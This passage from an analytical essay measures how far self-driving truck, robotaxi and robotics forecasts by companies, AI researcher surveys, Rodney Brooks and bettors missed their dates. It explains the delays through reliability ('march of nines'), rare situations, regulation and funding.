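The ratio also depends on which forecast it starts from. By November 2022, Aurora was aiming to launch at the end of 2024 (Aurora, 2022), and in October 2024 it postponed the launch again, to April 2025. Its three forecasts of the same event have ratios of 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0. Companies usually learn of a delay before the public does and then announce a new date, so their last forecast before a launch tends to look very accurate. The first forecast is a better test of how well they could predict the launch.

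The ratio can make very short forecasts look worse than they are. In May 2026 Aurora was on track to remove the observers by the end of June, and it removed them on 22 July. The delay was only three weeks, but the ratio is 1.4, nearly as bad as for the original promise.

Progress reports gave little warning of the delays. In April 2023 Aurora described its system as "feature complete", with only validation and performance improvements left, but it took another two years to launch. In November 2023, almost 18 months before its first driverless load, the company rated itself 84 percent ready, according to FreightWaves' *The leaders, followers and also-rans in autonomous trucking*.

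Kodiak's record also depends on the milestone. In early 2024 it planned to start driverless service between Dallas and Houston that year. In December 2024 its trucks began hauling sand with nobody in the cab, on oilfield roads rather than the highway. Kodiak was on time if the milestone is driverless work for a paying customer. But as of 1 December 2026, it was still approaching its first driverless run on the Dallas–Houston highway, according to Fisher. A launch there on 31 December 2026 would give a ratio of about 3.

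### Tesla's forecasts

Elon Musk has made more forecasts about self-driving than any other executive, and he has missed most of them by a wide margin. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. Tesla never demonstrated such a drive. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner reported a trip from Los Angeles to the coast of South Carolina without taking over, though he sat behind the wheel throughout. If his trip counts, the promise took 7.7 times as long to fulfill as Musk forecast, but a stricter judge would call it unfulfilled.

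In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He expected a software update to convert cars that customers already owned. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began carrying some passengers without one in January 2026. Counting only the start of a service, those dates would give ratios of actual to forecast time of 3.6 and 4.0, but Musk had promised a million cars. In July 2025 he predicted that the service would reach half the US population by the end of that year. It reached parts of Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Bay Area cars still had a person in the driver's seat.

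Musk's forecasts for Optimus started better. In August 2021 he expected a prototype the next year, and Tesla showed one walking on stage in September 2022. In July 2024 he promised "genuinely useful" robots working inside Tesla in 2025, and in January 2025 he expected several thousand of them by December. In January 2026 he acknowledged that Optimus was still in research and development.

Some of these delays probably have little to do with automation. In November 2017 Tesla unveiled the Semi, an electric truck that needs a human driver, and promised production in 2019. It delivered the first trucks in December 2022, after 2.4 times as long as promised. Because Tesla is also late with ordinary engineering, its self-driving dates are a poor guide to how much longer automation takes than other technology.

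### Why investors expected trucks before robotaxis

Around 2020 many investors and executives came to believe that driverless trucks would become a large business before robotaxis did. The valuations of the four leading truck developers rose 544 percent in the year to mid-2021, compared with 12 percent for the four largest robotaxi companies, according to Axios' *Autonomous trucks wow Wall Street* (2021). In the first half of 2021, investors put $5.6 billion into trucking developers. That July, TuSimple, Aurora, Embark and Plus (now PlusAI) were together valued at about $28 billion, on the stock market or in planned mergers.

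The argument for trucks was partly economic. Freight companies were short of drivers, especially for long trips, whereas a robotaxi company had to create its own demand. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook said long trips were also the easiest to automate. Aurora had switched its focus from robotaxis to trucks about a year earlier and planned to launch trucks in 2023 and ride-hailing in 2024.

Robotaxis reached large-scale commercial use well ahead of driverless trucks. By early 2026, Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, while Aurora's driverless fleet was still doing the work of about eight ordinary trucks. Aurora has not launched its ride-hailing service.

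In 2018, Urmson had given good reasons to expect this order. He told Axios that long-haul trucking was neither a safe nor a smart place to start. City driving offered faster learning and lower speeds, he said, and he doubted that sensors had enough range for a truck. He changed his mind after Aurora bought two lidar companies. In a later interview with InsideEVs, he described companies that had moved into trucking because freeways looked easy as "ill-informed".

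His 2018 reasons have held up better than the investors' 2021 expectations. Funding also played a part, because Alphabet supported Waymo's robotaxis through years of losses and most truck developers had no parent company like that. The investors may have been right about demand, since carriers do want driverless trucks, but that demand couldn't make the trucks ready any sooner.

### What ended the failed trucking companies

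Four well-known developers left American trucking between 2020 and 2023. None had a regular driverless highway service when it left, so slow technical progress contributed to every exit, but the immediate causes differed.

Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, wanted computers to drive its trucks on the highway and remote drivers to steer them through cities. It ran an unmanned truck on a closed road in 2018 and on a live highway in 2019, according to a post-mortem by its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, quoted in Image Sensors World's *Starsky Post-Mortem* (2020). The company closed in 2020 after failing to raise another round of funding. Seltz-Axmacher also blamed the technology, because each improvement in the software cost more than the last, and he thought investors undervalued the safety work that Starsky needed to do.

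Embark's problem was also financial. When it went public in November 2021, investors withdrew $300 million at the last minute, leaving it with $314 million. Interest rates then rose, and Embark's share price fell below $1. It had no truck maker as a partner and could not find a lender. In March 2023 it laid off 70 percent of its San Francisco staff, and that May it sold itself for $71 million, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking 2023*. Its planned merger had valued it at $4.55 billion less than two years earlier.

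TuSimple still held $776.8 million in September 2023, shortly before it decided to close its American business. Its troubles were mainly legal and internal rather than financial. US authorities were investigating its ties to China, its board dismissed the chief executive in October 2022, and Navistar ended their partnership that December. Its technology had also failed in April 2022, when one of its trucks acted on an outdated command, swerved across a highway near Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. After deciding to close the American business, the company shifted its work to Asia, where its controlling shareholder had other businesses.

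In April 2023 the head of Waymo's trucking arm, Waymo Via, described the delay as "a few quarters, not years", according to Axios' *Self-driving trucks struggle to deliver*. Three months later Waymo shelved almost all of its trucking work to focus on robotaxis. Alphabet was cutting costs, and robotaxis were closer to earning money. Waymo did not rule out returning to trucks, so the decision is weak evidence that it thought the problem unsolvable.

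Aurora lost $1.7 billion in 2022 and needed more cash to reach its launch. It raised $820 million in July 2023, the same month Waymo shelved its trucks. Without that money, Aurora's promise would probably be another "never" in the table, even with the same technology.

### Promises that companies kept

Several companies met their dates, mostly when they promised a demonstration or a narrow service. TuSimple planned to run a truck with nobody aboard by the end of 2021, and that December its truck drove 80 miles at night in Arizona. But this was a pilot on one carefully prepared route, and TuSimple never turned it into a regular highway service in the United States.

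Gatik kept a promise to make real deliveries without a driver by choosing an easier job than long-haul trucking. It runs box trucks, which are much smaller than long-haul trucks, on short fixed routes between warehouses and shops. The routes avoid schools and hospitals, and the trucks keep to the right-hand lane and make three right turns instead of one left. Gatik removed the driver from a Walmart route in Arkansas in August 2021, almost four years before Aurora's first driverless load.

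Agility, the maker of the Digit humanoid, made a similarly modest promise. In September 2023 it said its first customers would receive robots in 2024, and by June 2024 Digits were moving plastic boxes in the GXO warehouse. Agility had promised only deliveries, so it kept its promise even though the robots' output was low.

After years of declining to name a launch date, Torc announced in July 2023 that it would launch in 2027, and that was still its target in late 2026. It had allowed itself about four and a half years, far longer than Aurora did in 2021 for the same kind of product.

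### Two biases in the record

Companies make these promises partly to raise money. A start-up with no revenue has to persuade investors that revenue is coming, and a launch three years away is much easier to finance than one ten years away. Aurora, TuSimple and Embark all gave their most ambitious dates around the time they were going public. A more cautious company might have raised less money or never become well known, so public promises tend to be more optimistic than the industry's engineers are.

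Companies with other sources of money were more careful. Sasko Cuklev, who ran Volvo's work on driverless highway trucks, had watched the industry's expected launch move from 2019 to 2021 and then to 2024 or 2025. In FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking developers slow their roll*, from December 2022, he said Volvo didn't talk about timing as technology companies did because "we don't have that need". Torc could also wait, because it belongs to Daimler Truck. Two truck makers are a small sample, and Tesla was wildly optimistic despite having plenty of money, but a date from a company that is raising money still deserves more doubt than one from a company that isn't.

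The other bias comes from leaving out forecasts by companies that have closed. These forecasts can never come true, so they have no finite slippage ratio, and omitting them makes the record look much better. Of the 16 promises in the table with dates that have passed, eight came true, counting the Tesla owner's trip, and their median ratio is about 1.1. Including the other eight raises the median to at least 1.9. The 16 promises are a selection of well-known cases, several from the same company, so neither median is reliable for the industry as a whole.

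But a company's closure doesn't always mean that its forecast about the technology was far off. TuSimple and Navistar promised a driverless truck for 2024, and their partnership collapsed. Trucks made by Navistar, which now trades as International, have been running without observers since July 2026, using Aurora's system. Counted from TuSimple's original announcement, the ratio of actual to forecast time is about 1.4, although a separate company still adds the equipment after the trucks leave the factory. TuSimple's promise to its investors failed completely, but its forecast of when such a truck would be on the road was off by less than two years.

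## What surveys, forecasters and bets predicted

Economists, AI researchers and people betting their own money have less reason than companies to predict early dates, but many of their forecasts were also wrong, and some were far too pessimistic.

### Truck driving as a job computers could not do

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used truck driving as an example of work that computers could hardly do. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge the speed of approaching cars, watch for pedestrians and guess what other drivers will do. Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine" discovering rules that would reproduce this behaviour.

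The evidence at the time supported the pessimists. In March 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entry covered less than eight miles of a course of about 140 miles. But five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course the next year, and in October 2010 Google revealed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with people ready to take over. The pessimists were right for about six years about what engineers could demonstrate, and for 16 years about driverless services, until Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020.

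Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University quoted the left-turn example in *The Future of Employment* (2013) to show how quickly such judgements could go out of date. They put the probability of automation for heavy-truck drivers at 79 percent.

Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model that related those labels to nine characteristics of a job, such as the need for manual dexterity, originality or negotiation, and used it to score 702 occupations. The 79 percent is the model's estimate of the probability that truck driving belonged with the automatable jobs, and people often misread it. It is not the share of drivers who would lose their work, which Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate for any occupation. They gave no firm date either, writing only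 that high-risk occupations might become automatable in "perhaps a decade or two".

The forecast period, a decade or two from 2013, runs from 2023 to 2033. At its start no company was running a regular driverless freight service on American highways, and by the end of 2026 a few were. The rating was right about the direction, but its timing was too vague for a haulage company to use in deciding when to stop hiring. The same model gave mathematicians a less than 5 percent probability of automation, which now looks harder to defend than its figure for truck drivers.

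### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have given more precise dates. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 replied. The questions covered 32 tasks and several occupations, and each task went to a random group of at least 24 people.

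Some respondents named the years by which a task would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely to be feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The median date is where the average curve reaches 50 percent.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two repeats of the survey, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Only 17 percent of the people contacted took part in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, but the team compared respondents with non-respondents and found no sign of a large bias.

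In the later surveys, a task counted as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab wanted to. An occupation counted as fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, even if employers had not adopted them. The truck question was about the occupation, so it set a higher standard than the questions about laundry or LEGO, which were about tasks.

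The table compares the 2016 medians with what had happened by early December 2026. The first four milestones are physical and the last four are mental. The slippage ratios are counted from June 2016.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 survey | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Driving automated on a few highway routes, but not the whole job | Not yet due |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Probably not reached, mainly because of speed | About 1.9 so far |
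| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised robot hardware | Late 2024 | Apparently not reached | About 1.3 so far |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | Early 2028 | Reached in substance in April 2026 | 0.8 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | 2019 | 0.9 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | Early 2026 | 2023 | 0.7 |
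| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | November 2025 | 0.3 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Largely reached in 2026 | 0.2 |

In 2016 researchers expected a robot to fold laundry about 28 years before AI could match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, but AI matched the students first. They made a similar mistake in 2023, when they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Less than three years later, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the seven, as Live Science reported in September 2026.

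### The race that robots won early

Running is the only physical task in the table on which the researchers were too pessimistic. On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese electronics company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. It navigated by itself, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Jacob Kiplimo had set the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds in Lisbon the month before.

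The survey question was about a 5 km race, and nobody seems to have staged exactly that race against the world's best runners. But the robot averaged 11 minutes 57 seconds per 5 km over 21 km, which is faster than the human road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds for a single 5 km. The researchers' milestone can reasonably be counted as met.

Progress in the final year was very fast. At the first Beijing half-marathon for robots, in April 2025, 21 humanoids started and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators guided them throughout. Anyone extrapolating from that race would probably have thought 2028 was too early.

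Sprints at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 supported the April result. A robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. The best robot time a year earlier had been over 12 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Tiangong Ultra also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record. Global Times and China Today are Chinese state media, but the Associated Press also reported the sprints, including an 8.86-second run the day before the final (ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026).

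One robot ran the 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance and crashed when it had to stop, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). Sprinting down a clear lane is close to the kind of walking that robots learn well in simulation, so a robot that can do it may be no better at folding a shirt.

### Laundry, LEGO and trucks

The laundry forecast has proved too optimistic. The survey required a robot to fold as quickly and as well as a shop employee, who can fold a T-shirt in well under a minute. Physical Intelligence's robots fold T-shirts reliably, but the company allowed them up to 200 seconds per shirt, and Dyna's robot was slower than a person even at folding napkins.

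The result is open to some argument because the later surveys asked only whether a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it tried. A laboratory that spent a year working only on one brand's T-shirts might well succeed. The more natural reading of the question includes mixed laundry, and the evidence that a laboratory could manage that is still weak. Either way, the median date of early 2022 was too soon, because the robots of that year fell far short of a shop employee's standard.

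The LEGO task is harder to judge because few developers have attempted the survey's version of it. Robots have built small structures from basic bricks, but "any LEGO set" includes models with thousands of pieces, some tiny, flexible or hidden inside the finished model. No widely reported demonstration comes close to that. The forecasting site Metaculus has used a similar test, assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, as one of the conditions in a question about general AI. To pass either test, a robot would need fine control and the ability to notice, hundreds of steps in, that it had put a piece in the wrong place.

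The truck forecast still has a year to run. Aurora's trucks already drive on some southern highways without an observer, and its subscription costs less than a driver. The 2027 median looks about right if the question is read generously, as covering only highway driving in suitable weather. But Aurora is still losing money on the service, and its trucks don't do the rest of a driver's job, such as securing loads. If the question covers the whole occupation, the answer will almost certainly still be no at the end of 2027.

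Researchers trained in different parts of the world gave similar forecasts for trucks. In 2016 the median forecast was 10.2 years among those who had studied in Asia, 10.6 among those who had studied in North America and 13.2 among those who had studied in Europe. But for retail salespeople, the Asian median was 10 years and the North American one was 20. The agreement about trucks may have reflected how much everyone had heard about self-driving vehicles in 2016, so it is weak evidence for the date.

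### What a median date means

A median of 2022 means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen after 2022 as before it. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of their milestones should arrive after the median date, so a late arrival doesn't by itself show that a forecast was wrong.

A simple model shows how surprising each outcome is. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of arriving in any year, and that forecasters think it has an even chance of arriving within m years. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after t years is

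P(t) = 2^(−t/m).

For laundry, the median m was 5.6 years and 10.5 years have passed, so the probability of still waiting is 2^(−10.5/5.6), or 27 percent. For LEGO it is 42 percent. Neither delay would much surprise someone who believed the median. The running robots had a 44 percent chance of winning within 9.9 years, given a median of 11.8 years.

The mathematics results are more surprising. The median forecast for AI matching the best Putnam entrants was 33.8 years, which implies about an 18 percent chance of it happening within 9.5 years. For publishable theorems, the chance was about 15 percent. These figures are rough because the respondents' own curves didn't have exactly this shape, but on this model the researchers' biggest error in 2016 was underestimating AI at mathematics rather than overestimating robots at laundry.

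The late results for two object-handling tasks, folding and LEGO, should also count as closer to one missed forecast than to two. Both tasks depend on robot hands and on training data for them, so a delay in one makes a delay in the other more likely.

The dates also depend on how the question is asked. People who gave probabilities for fixed years consistently implied later dates than people who named years for fixed probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the first group's median for machines that outperform people at every task was 34 years away, and the second group's was 17. Grace and colleagues count this as evidence against relying on any one answer. With differences this large, a gap of a year or two between forecasts hardly matters.

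### How the forecasts changed

By 2022 and 2023, researchers had become less optimistic about many of the tasks they had considered in 2016. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare, the forecast dates had moved later for 15 and earlier for three. The forecast date for truck driving had also moved later. Some of this shift is unavoidable, since a forecast that something will happen in 2022 has to change once that year has passed without it.

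The change between the last two surveys is more informative, because ChatGPT came out between them. Among people who named years for fixed probabilities, the expected wait fell by about six years for a bestselling AI novel and about three and a half years for a robot that could outrun people. For laundry, LEGO and truck driving, it changed by less than a year, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Researchers evidently didn't expect a breakthrough in language to help much with robot hands or trucks. That view was defensible in October 2023, although RT-2 had provided the first convincing evidence against it a few months earlier.

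In 2023 the survey team also added a physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new house with no more information than an electrician would get. Respondents expected this to take longer to automate than laundry or LEGO. Wiring a house is a better test of general manipulation than either, because the robot would have to pull cable through awkward spaces and couldn't practise on the same house twice.

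### Forecasts from the car industry

People who work on automated vehicles have also pushed back their forecasts. The consulting firm McKinsey surveys industry experts every two years. In 2023, the experts expected driverless trucking to become viable by 2031. According to McKinsey's *Where to next?*, by 2025 they had moved that date to 2032 and the date for the large-scale spread of robotaxis from 2029 to 2030.

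The one-year delay could be a sign of a much larger error, because two years of work had brought viable driverless trucking only one year closer, from eight years away to seven. If the date kept slipping by half a year every year, the remaining seven years would take 14, and driverless trucking would become viable in about 2039. Two surveys are far too few to establish such a trend, and the experts must have a demanding idea of viability, since Aurora was already running driverless trucks.

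The experts' cost estimates changed more than their dates. They raised the expected cost of developing driverless trucks by 50 to 60 percent, but their estimate for robotaxis rose only slightly. McKinsey says this is because robotaxi companies had already begun to expand and so knew what the work would cost. For robotaxis and for trucks that drive the whole journey, the experts expected the software alone to need more than $3 billion of investment. That is far more than Kodiak has, which makes the experts' later date for trucks easier to understand.

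Goldman Sachs has acknowledged that higher levels of automation arrived more slowly than it forecast in 2022, and it blames regulation and business models as well as technology. Its forecasts are for cars, not trucks. It cut its 2030 forecast for fully driverless (Level 4) cars from about 3.5 percent of new car sales to 2.5 percent, but raised its 2027 forecast for cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision from 24 percent to 30 percent.

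Even the revised forecast implies a worldwide fleet of a few million commercial driverless cars by 2030. Waymo had about 3,000 at the end of 2025, so the world's robotaxi fleet would have to grow several hundredfold in five years.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that robots will become dexterous without touch, has kept one of the most detailed public forecasting records. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In mid-2026 he reviewed them all again in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

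Most of Brooks's predictions give a "no earlier than" date. Such predictions can fail only if the event happens sooner, so anyone can get a perfect score by choosing dates far enough away. He deserves credit mainly because so many people disagreed with him at the time. He also tracks 20 forecasts that executives made around 2017. Of the 18 due by the end of 2025, none came true.

| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | No earlier than | His verdict | How it looks in late 2026 |
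|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points | 2021 | Disputes that existing services are driverless | Slightly too late, if the Phoenix suburbs count |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within their area | 2032 | Disputed | About eight years too late |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | Correct, called early | Almost certainly correct |
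| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Correct, called early | Probably correct |
| A robot that carries parcels from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | Correct, called early | Probably correct |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open | Open |

The second row is Brooks's most important miss, and he doesn't fully accept it. In 2018 he thought a driverless taxi service without fixed stops was at least 14 years away. Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, six and a half years after his forecast, so the ratio is less than 0.5. At the start of 2025 Brooks conceded that the service looked and felt like what he had described, eight years early, but he put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing". He uses this for events that appear to have happened but, in his view, differ from what people were promising.

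He objects that people still help the cars. Waymo's remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dark traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He believes the cars request help every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

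These are good reasons to ask how much labour a robotaxi saves, but weak reasons to say that it isn't driverless. Nobody in the car or elsewhere is steering or braking, and the SAE standard allows a Level 4 vehicle to receive this kind of remote advice. Brooks would also lose one of his predictions without his strict definition. For his 50-city prediction, he accepts services with remote helpers. That makes the prediction harder for him to win, but Waymo operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and he sees no way for it to reach 50 in 2027.

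The two robot predictions that he judged early are better supported, but his reason, that eight of the ten years have passed without visible progress, is not entirely convincing. Robots had also made little visible progress towards outrunning people by April 2025, yet they did it 12 months later. Elder care is different because a robot that could do the work would still need a long record of doing it safely.

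Brooks thinks he has been slightly too optimistic overall. He expected researchers to show a parcel-carrying robot in the laboratory by about now, and governments to pay for basic research on care for the elderly, and neither happened. He probably was too optimistic about robots, but he was too pessimistic about taxis. A reader who followed his 2018 list would have ignored most of the hype about home robots and been surprised by Waymo.

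### Bets on self-driving cars

People who bet on a forecast have to agree in advance on what would count as success. In *Self-driving car bets*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) describes losing about a dozen bets. In 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023, which he thought was 60 percent likely. When the bets came due, Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified.

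A dozen lost bets sounds like a terrible record, but they were all about essentially the same event. One failure can't show whether 60 percent was a foolish estimate. Christiano thinks that he should have said 30 to 40 percent, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. A standard way to score probabilities supports this. If the right probability is q and someone says p, the expected penalty for the error is

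(p − q)².

If q is 35 percent, the middle of his range, forecasts of 60 and 10 percent both have a penalty of 0.0625. But nobody can observe q, and the sceptics who said 10 percent and won their bets may have been right.

By Christiano's account, not everybody was too optimistic. Almost everyone he talked to thought that 50 percent was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. The conversations were informal, and perhaps mostly with people inclined to bet against him, but they suggest that engineers' private expectations were much more cautious than the dates their employers announced.

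He concluded from the loss that the gap between a "pretty good" system and one good enough to use is larger than it looks from outside. He also thought people should be careful about applying this lesson to other jobs. Driving depends unusually heavily on never making a mistake in a rare situation, whereas a programmer can test code before anyone relies on it.

When a reader asked about the next five years, Christiano said he would take the same bet again for July 2028. His median for ten of the 50 largest US cities was two and a half years away, or about January 2026. That was too early, since Waymo had only five by then. If Waymo's expansion in 2026 went to plan, he was wrong by a year or less, and his original forecast has a ratio of about 1.5, the same as Aurora's first promise of driverless trucks.

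In another bet, John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, has wagered that fully self-driving cars will be available to passengers in major American cities by 1 January 2030. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, has bet against him, and the loser will give $10,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. The outcome could depend heavily on how the terms are defined. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* defines a major city as any of the ten largest in the country and requires the cars to meet SAE's Level 5.

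Waymo already carries paying passengers in Phoenix and Los Angeles, two of the ten cities in the bet. If Level 4 were enough, Carmack would have won years early. But the bet requires Level 5, which means driving anywhere in all conditions, with exceptions only for natural disasters and emergencies. No company claims to have such a car, and robotaxi companies have little reason to build one when they can choose where to operate. Atwood is therefore likely to win, even though people in several large American cities can already get into a car with nobody at the wheel, choose a destination and read a book on the way, which is what most people would have understood the bet to be about.

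## Why the forecasts went wrong

A forecast about automation can be wrong about when a machine will be able to do a task, when a company will start offering it as a service, or how fast that service will spread. Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, sorted forecasts for self-driving cars similarly. They collected 67 forecasts from research articles and reports, and others from companies, all made by September 2022. None of the forecasts of mass deployment had come true.

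Recent forecasters also left very little time between a working machine and a product. Their median forecast was 5.5 years for the technology to work and six years for people to be able to buy or use it. Researchers writing between 1967 and 1997 about self-driving cars on specially equipped highways allowed a median of 7.5 years for the technology and almost 30 for the product. These are small samples from different forecasters, but the earlier forecasters better anticipated a long gap. Google revealed its test cars ten years before the public could ride in one without a driver.

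Companies likewise delivered demonstrations, such as TuSimple's truck run with no one aboard, roughly on time, but most of their promised highway and robotaxi services launched late or never. A good explanation of the missed forecasts has to account for this difference.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, offered one explanation, the "march of nines", in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, a system that works 99 percent of the time has two, and each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before.

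If each tenfold cut in failures takes τ years, the time needed to get from a failure rate of f₀ to a failure rate of f₁ is

T = τ × log₁₀(f₀/f₁).

Suppose a car drives 99 percent of miles without a failure, so it fails about once every 100 miles. At 99.9999 percent, it would fail about once every million miles. Getting there means cutting the failure rate tenfold four times. If each tenfold cut takes two years, the car needs eight more years of work.

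A passenger can hardly tell these two cars apart. The first has an 82 percent chance of completing a 20-mile ride without a failure (0.99²⁰), and the second is almost certain to. In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close.

Two years per cut is an assumption, though it fits Karpathy's recollection that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. Progress looks slower in published data. Companies testing in California had to report disengagements, when a test driver took over from the software. Waymo (2017) reported that its rate of safety-related disengagements fell from 0.8 per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. By 2020 it was driving 29,945 miles per disengagement, according to The Robot Report, about 24 times as far as in 2015. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*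 (2025) used reports from Tesla owners and found that the distance between disengagements doubled about every 20 months.

| Basis for the estimate | Years per tenfold cut | Years from 99% to 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 2 | 8 |
| Karpathy's recollection of Tesla | 1.7 to 2.5 | 7 to 10 |
| Waymo's test cars, 2015 to 2020 | 3.6 | 14 |
| Tesla owners' reports | 5.5 | 22 |

The estimates in the last two rows are rough. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* points out that companies report different things and that some disengagements matter much more than others. Tesla owners may also use the software mainly where they expect it to work. Waymo also improved unevenly, fourfold in 2016 but only about 10 percent in 2017. Still, all four estimates imply that a car that performs flawlessly in a demonstration may be about a decade away from driving safely by itself.

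The march of nines best explains why driverless services started late, because it fits the recorded cases well. TuSimple needed only one good run on a prepared route, which required few nines of reliability. Gatik promised a regular driverless service and was early, but its short fixed routes left out many of the situations that cause failures. Aurora needed many more nines for a highway, and took two years to launch after calling its system "feature complete".

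### Situations that testing does not reveal

Rare situations are a large part of why each additional nine of reliability (going from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example) is so hard to reach. A problem that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many miles to find, so progress can continue at the same pace only if the fleet or the amount of simulated driving also grows tenfold.

Waymo (2019) reported driving 1.2 million miles in California in 2018, more than three times as many as in 2017, while its disengagement rate halved. At one disengagement every 11,017 miles, its engineers had only about 110 disengagements to study from the whole year.

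Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, the founder of Starsky, thought this made progress exponentially more expensive. *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) quotes a post in which he wrote that a better model makes new problems harder to find and needs more accurate data to improve. Karpathy's account sounds more optimistic because he describes each nine as the same amount of work. Both accounts can be right if a company's fleet grows quickly enough, since each nine might then take the same time but cost more. Alphabet could manage that, but it would be fatal for a start-up like Starsky, which had raised about $21 million in total.

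Some problems appear only once a fleet is large. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff, from whom the cars requested confirmation at some dark traffic lights. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights in a day, according to a company statement quoted by Brooks. Testing one car at a dark light would not have exposed the shortage of remote staff.

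Rare situations slow a service's expansion as well as its launch. Brooks reports that in May 2026, more than five years after its first public driverless rides, Waymo withdrew from freeways after several safety incidents. But a car doesn't have to handle every rare situation alone, because it can often stop and get advice from remote staff. Sceptics who expected rare situations to rule out robotaxis for decades underestimated how much this assistance could compensate.

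### The rest of the trucking job

A truck that can drive safely still needs someone to inspect it, fuel it and repair it. In 2022 Sasko Cuklev of Volvo also listed weigh stations, toll booths, links to customers' scheduling software and the question of who washes the truck, according to FreightWaves. He said the industry was paying attention only to the truck itself.

Almost half of Aurora's delay came after the company had judged its software good enough to drive alone. Aurora hauled its first load with an empty driver's seat 483 days after its original deadline, mainly because the driving system and its safety case had taken longer to finish. It then took another 451 days to put trucks into service without observers. This second delay began with Paccar's concern about prototype parts and ended when Aurora introduced a different truck.

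The dispute over warning triangles explains less of the delay. The rule was an obstacle to running without anyone aboard, but Aurora launched about six months before it received its waiver, so the rule can't have caused the first 483 days.

The law is also a weak explanation for the late start in Texas, which had allowed driverless vehicles since 2017. It explains much better where services have spread. California kept driverless trucks away from its ports for years after Texas had allowed them on its roads. In London, regulation may have been the final step. In 2013 Brad Templeton was asked when robotaxis would reach the city, and he half-jokingly answered 22 June 2026. He writes in *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026) that shortly before that date, three companies were waiting for regulators' permission to start.

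The cost of insurance affects how widely driverless trucks spread more than whether they launch, since a company can afford to insure a few trucks at a loss. Agrawal and colleagues note that high insurance, maintenance and safety costs could cancel out the economic benefits of automated vehicles.

### Money and incentives

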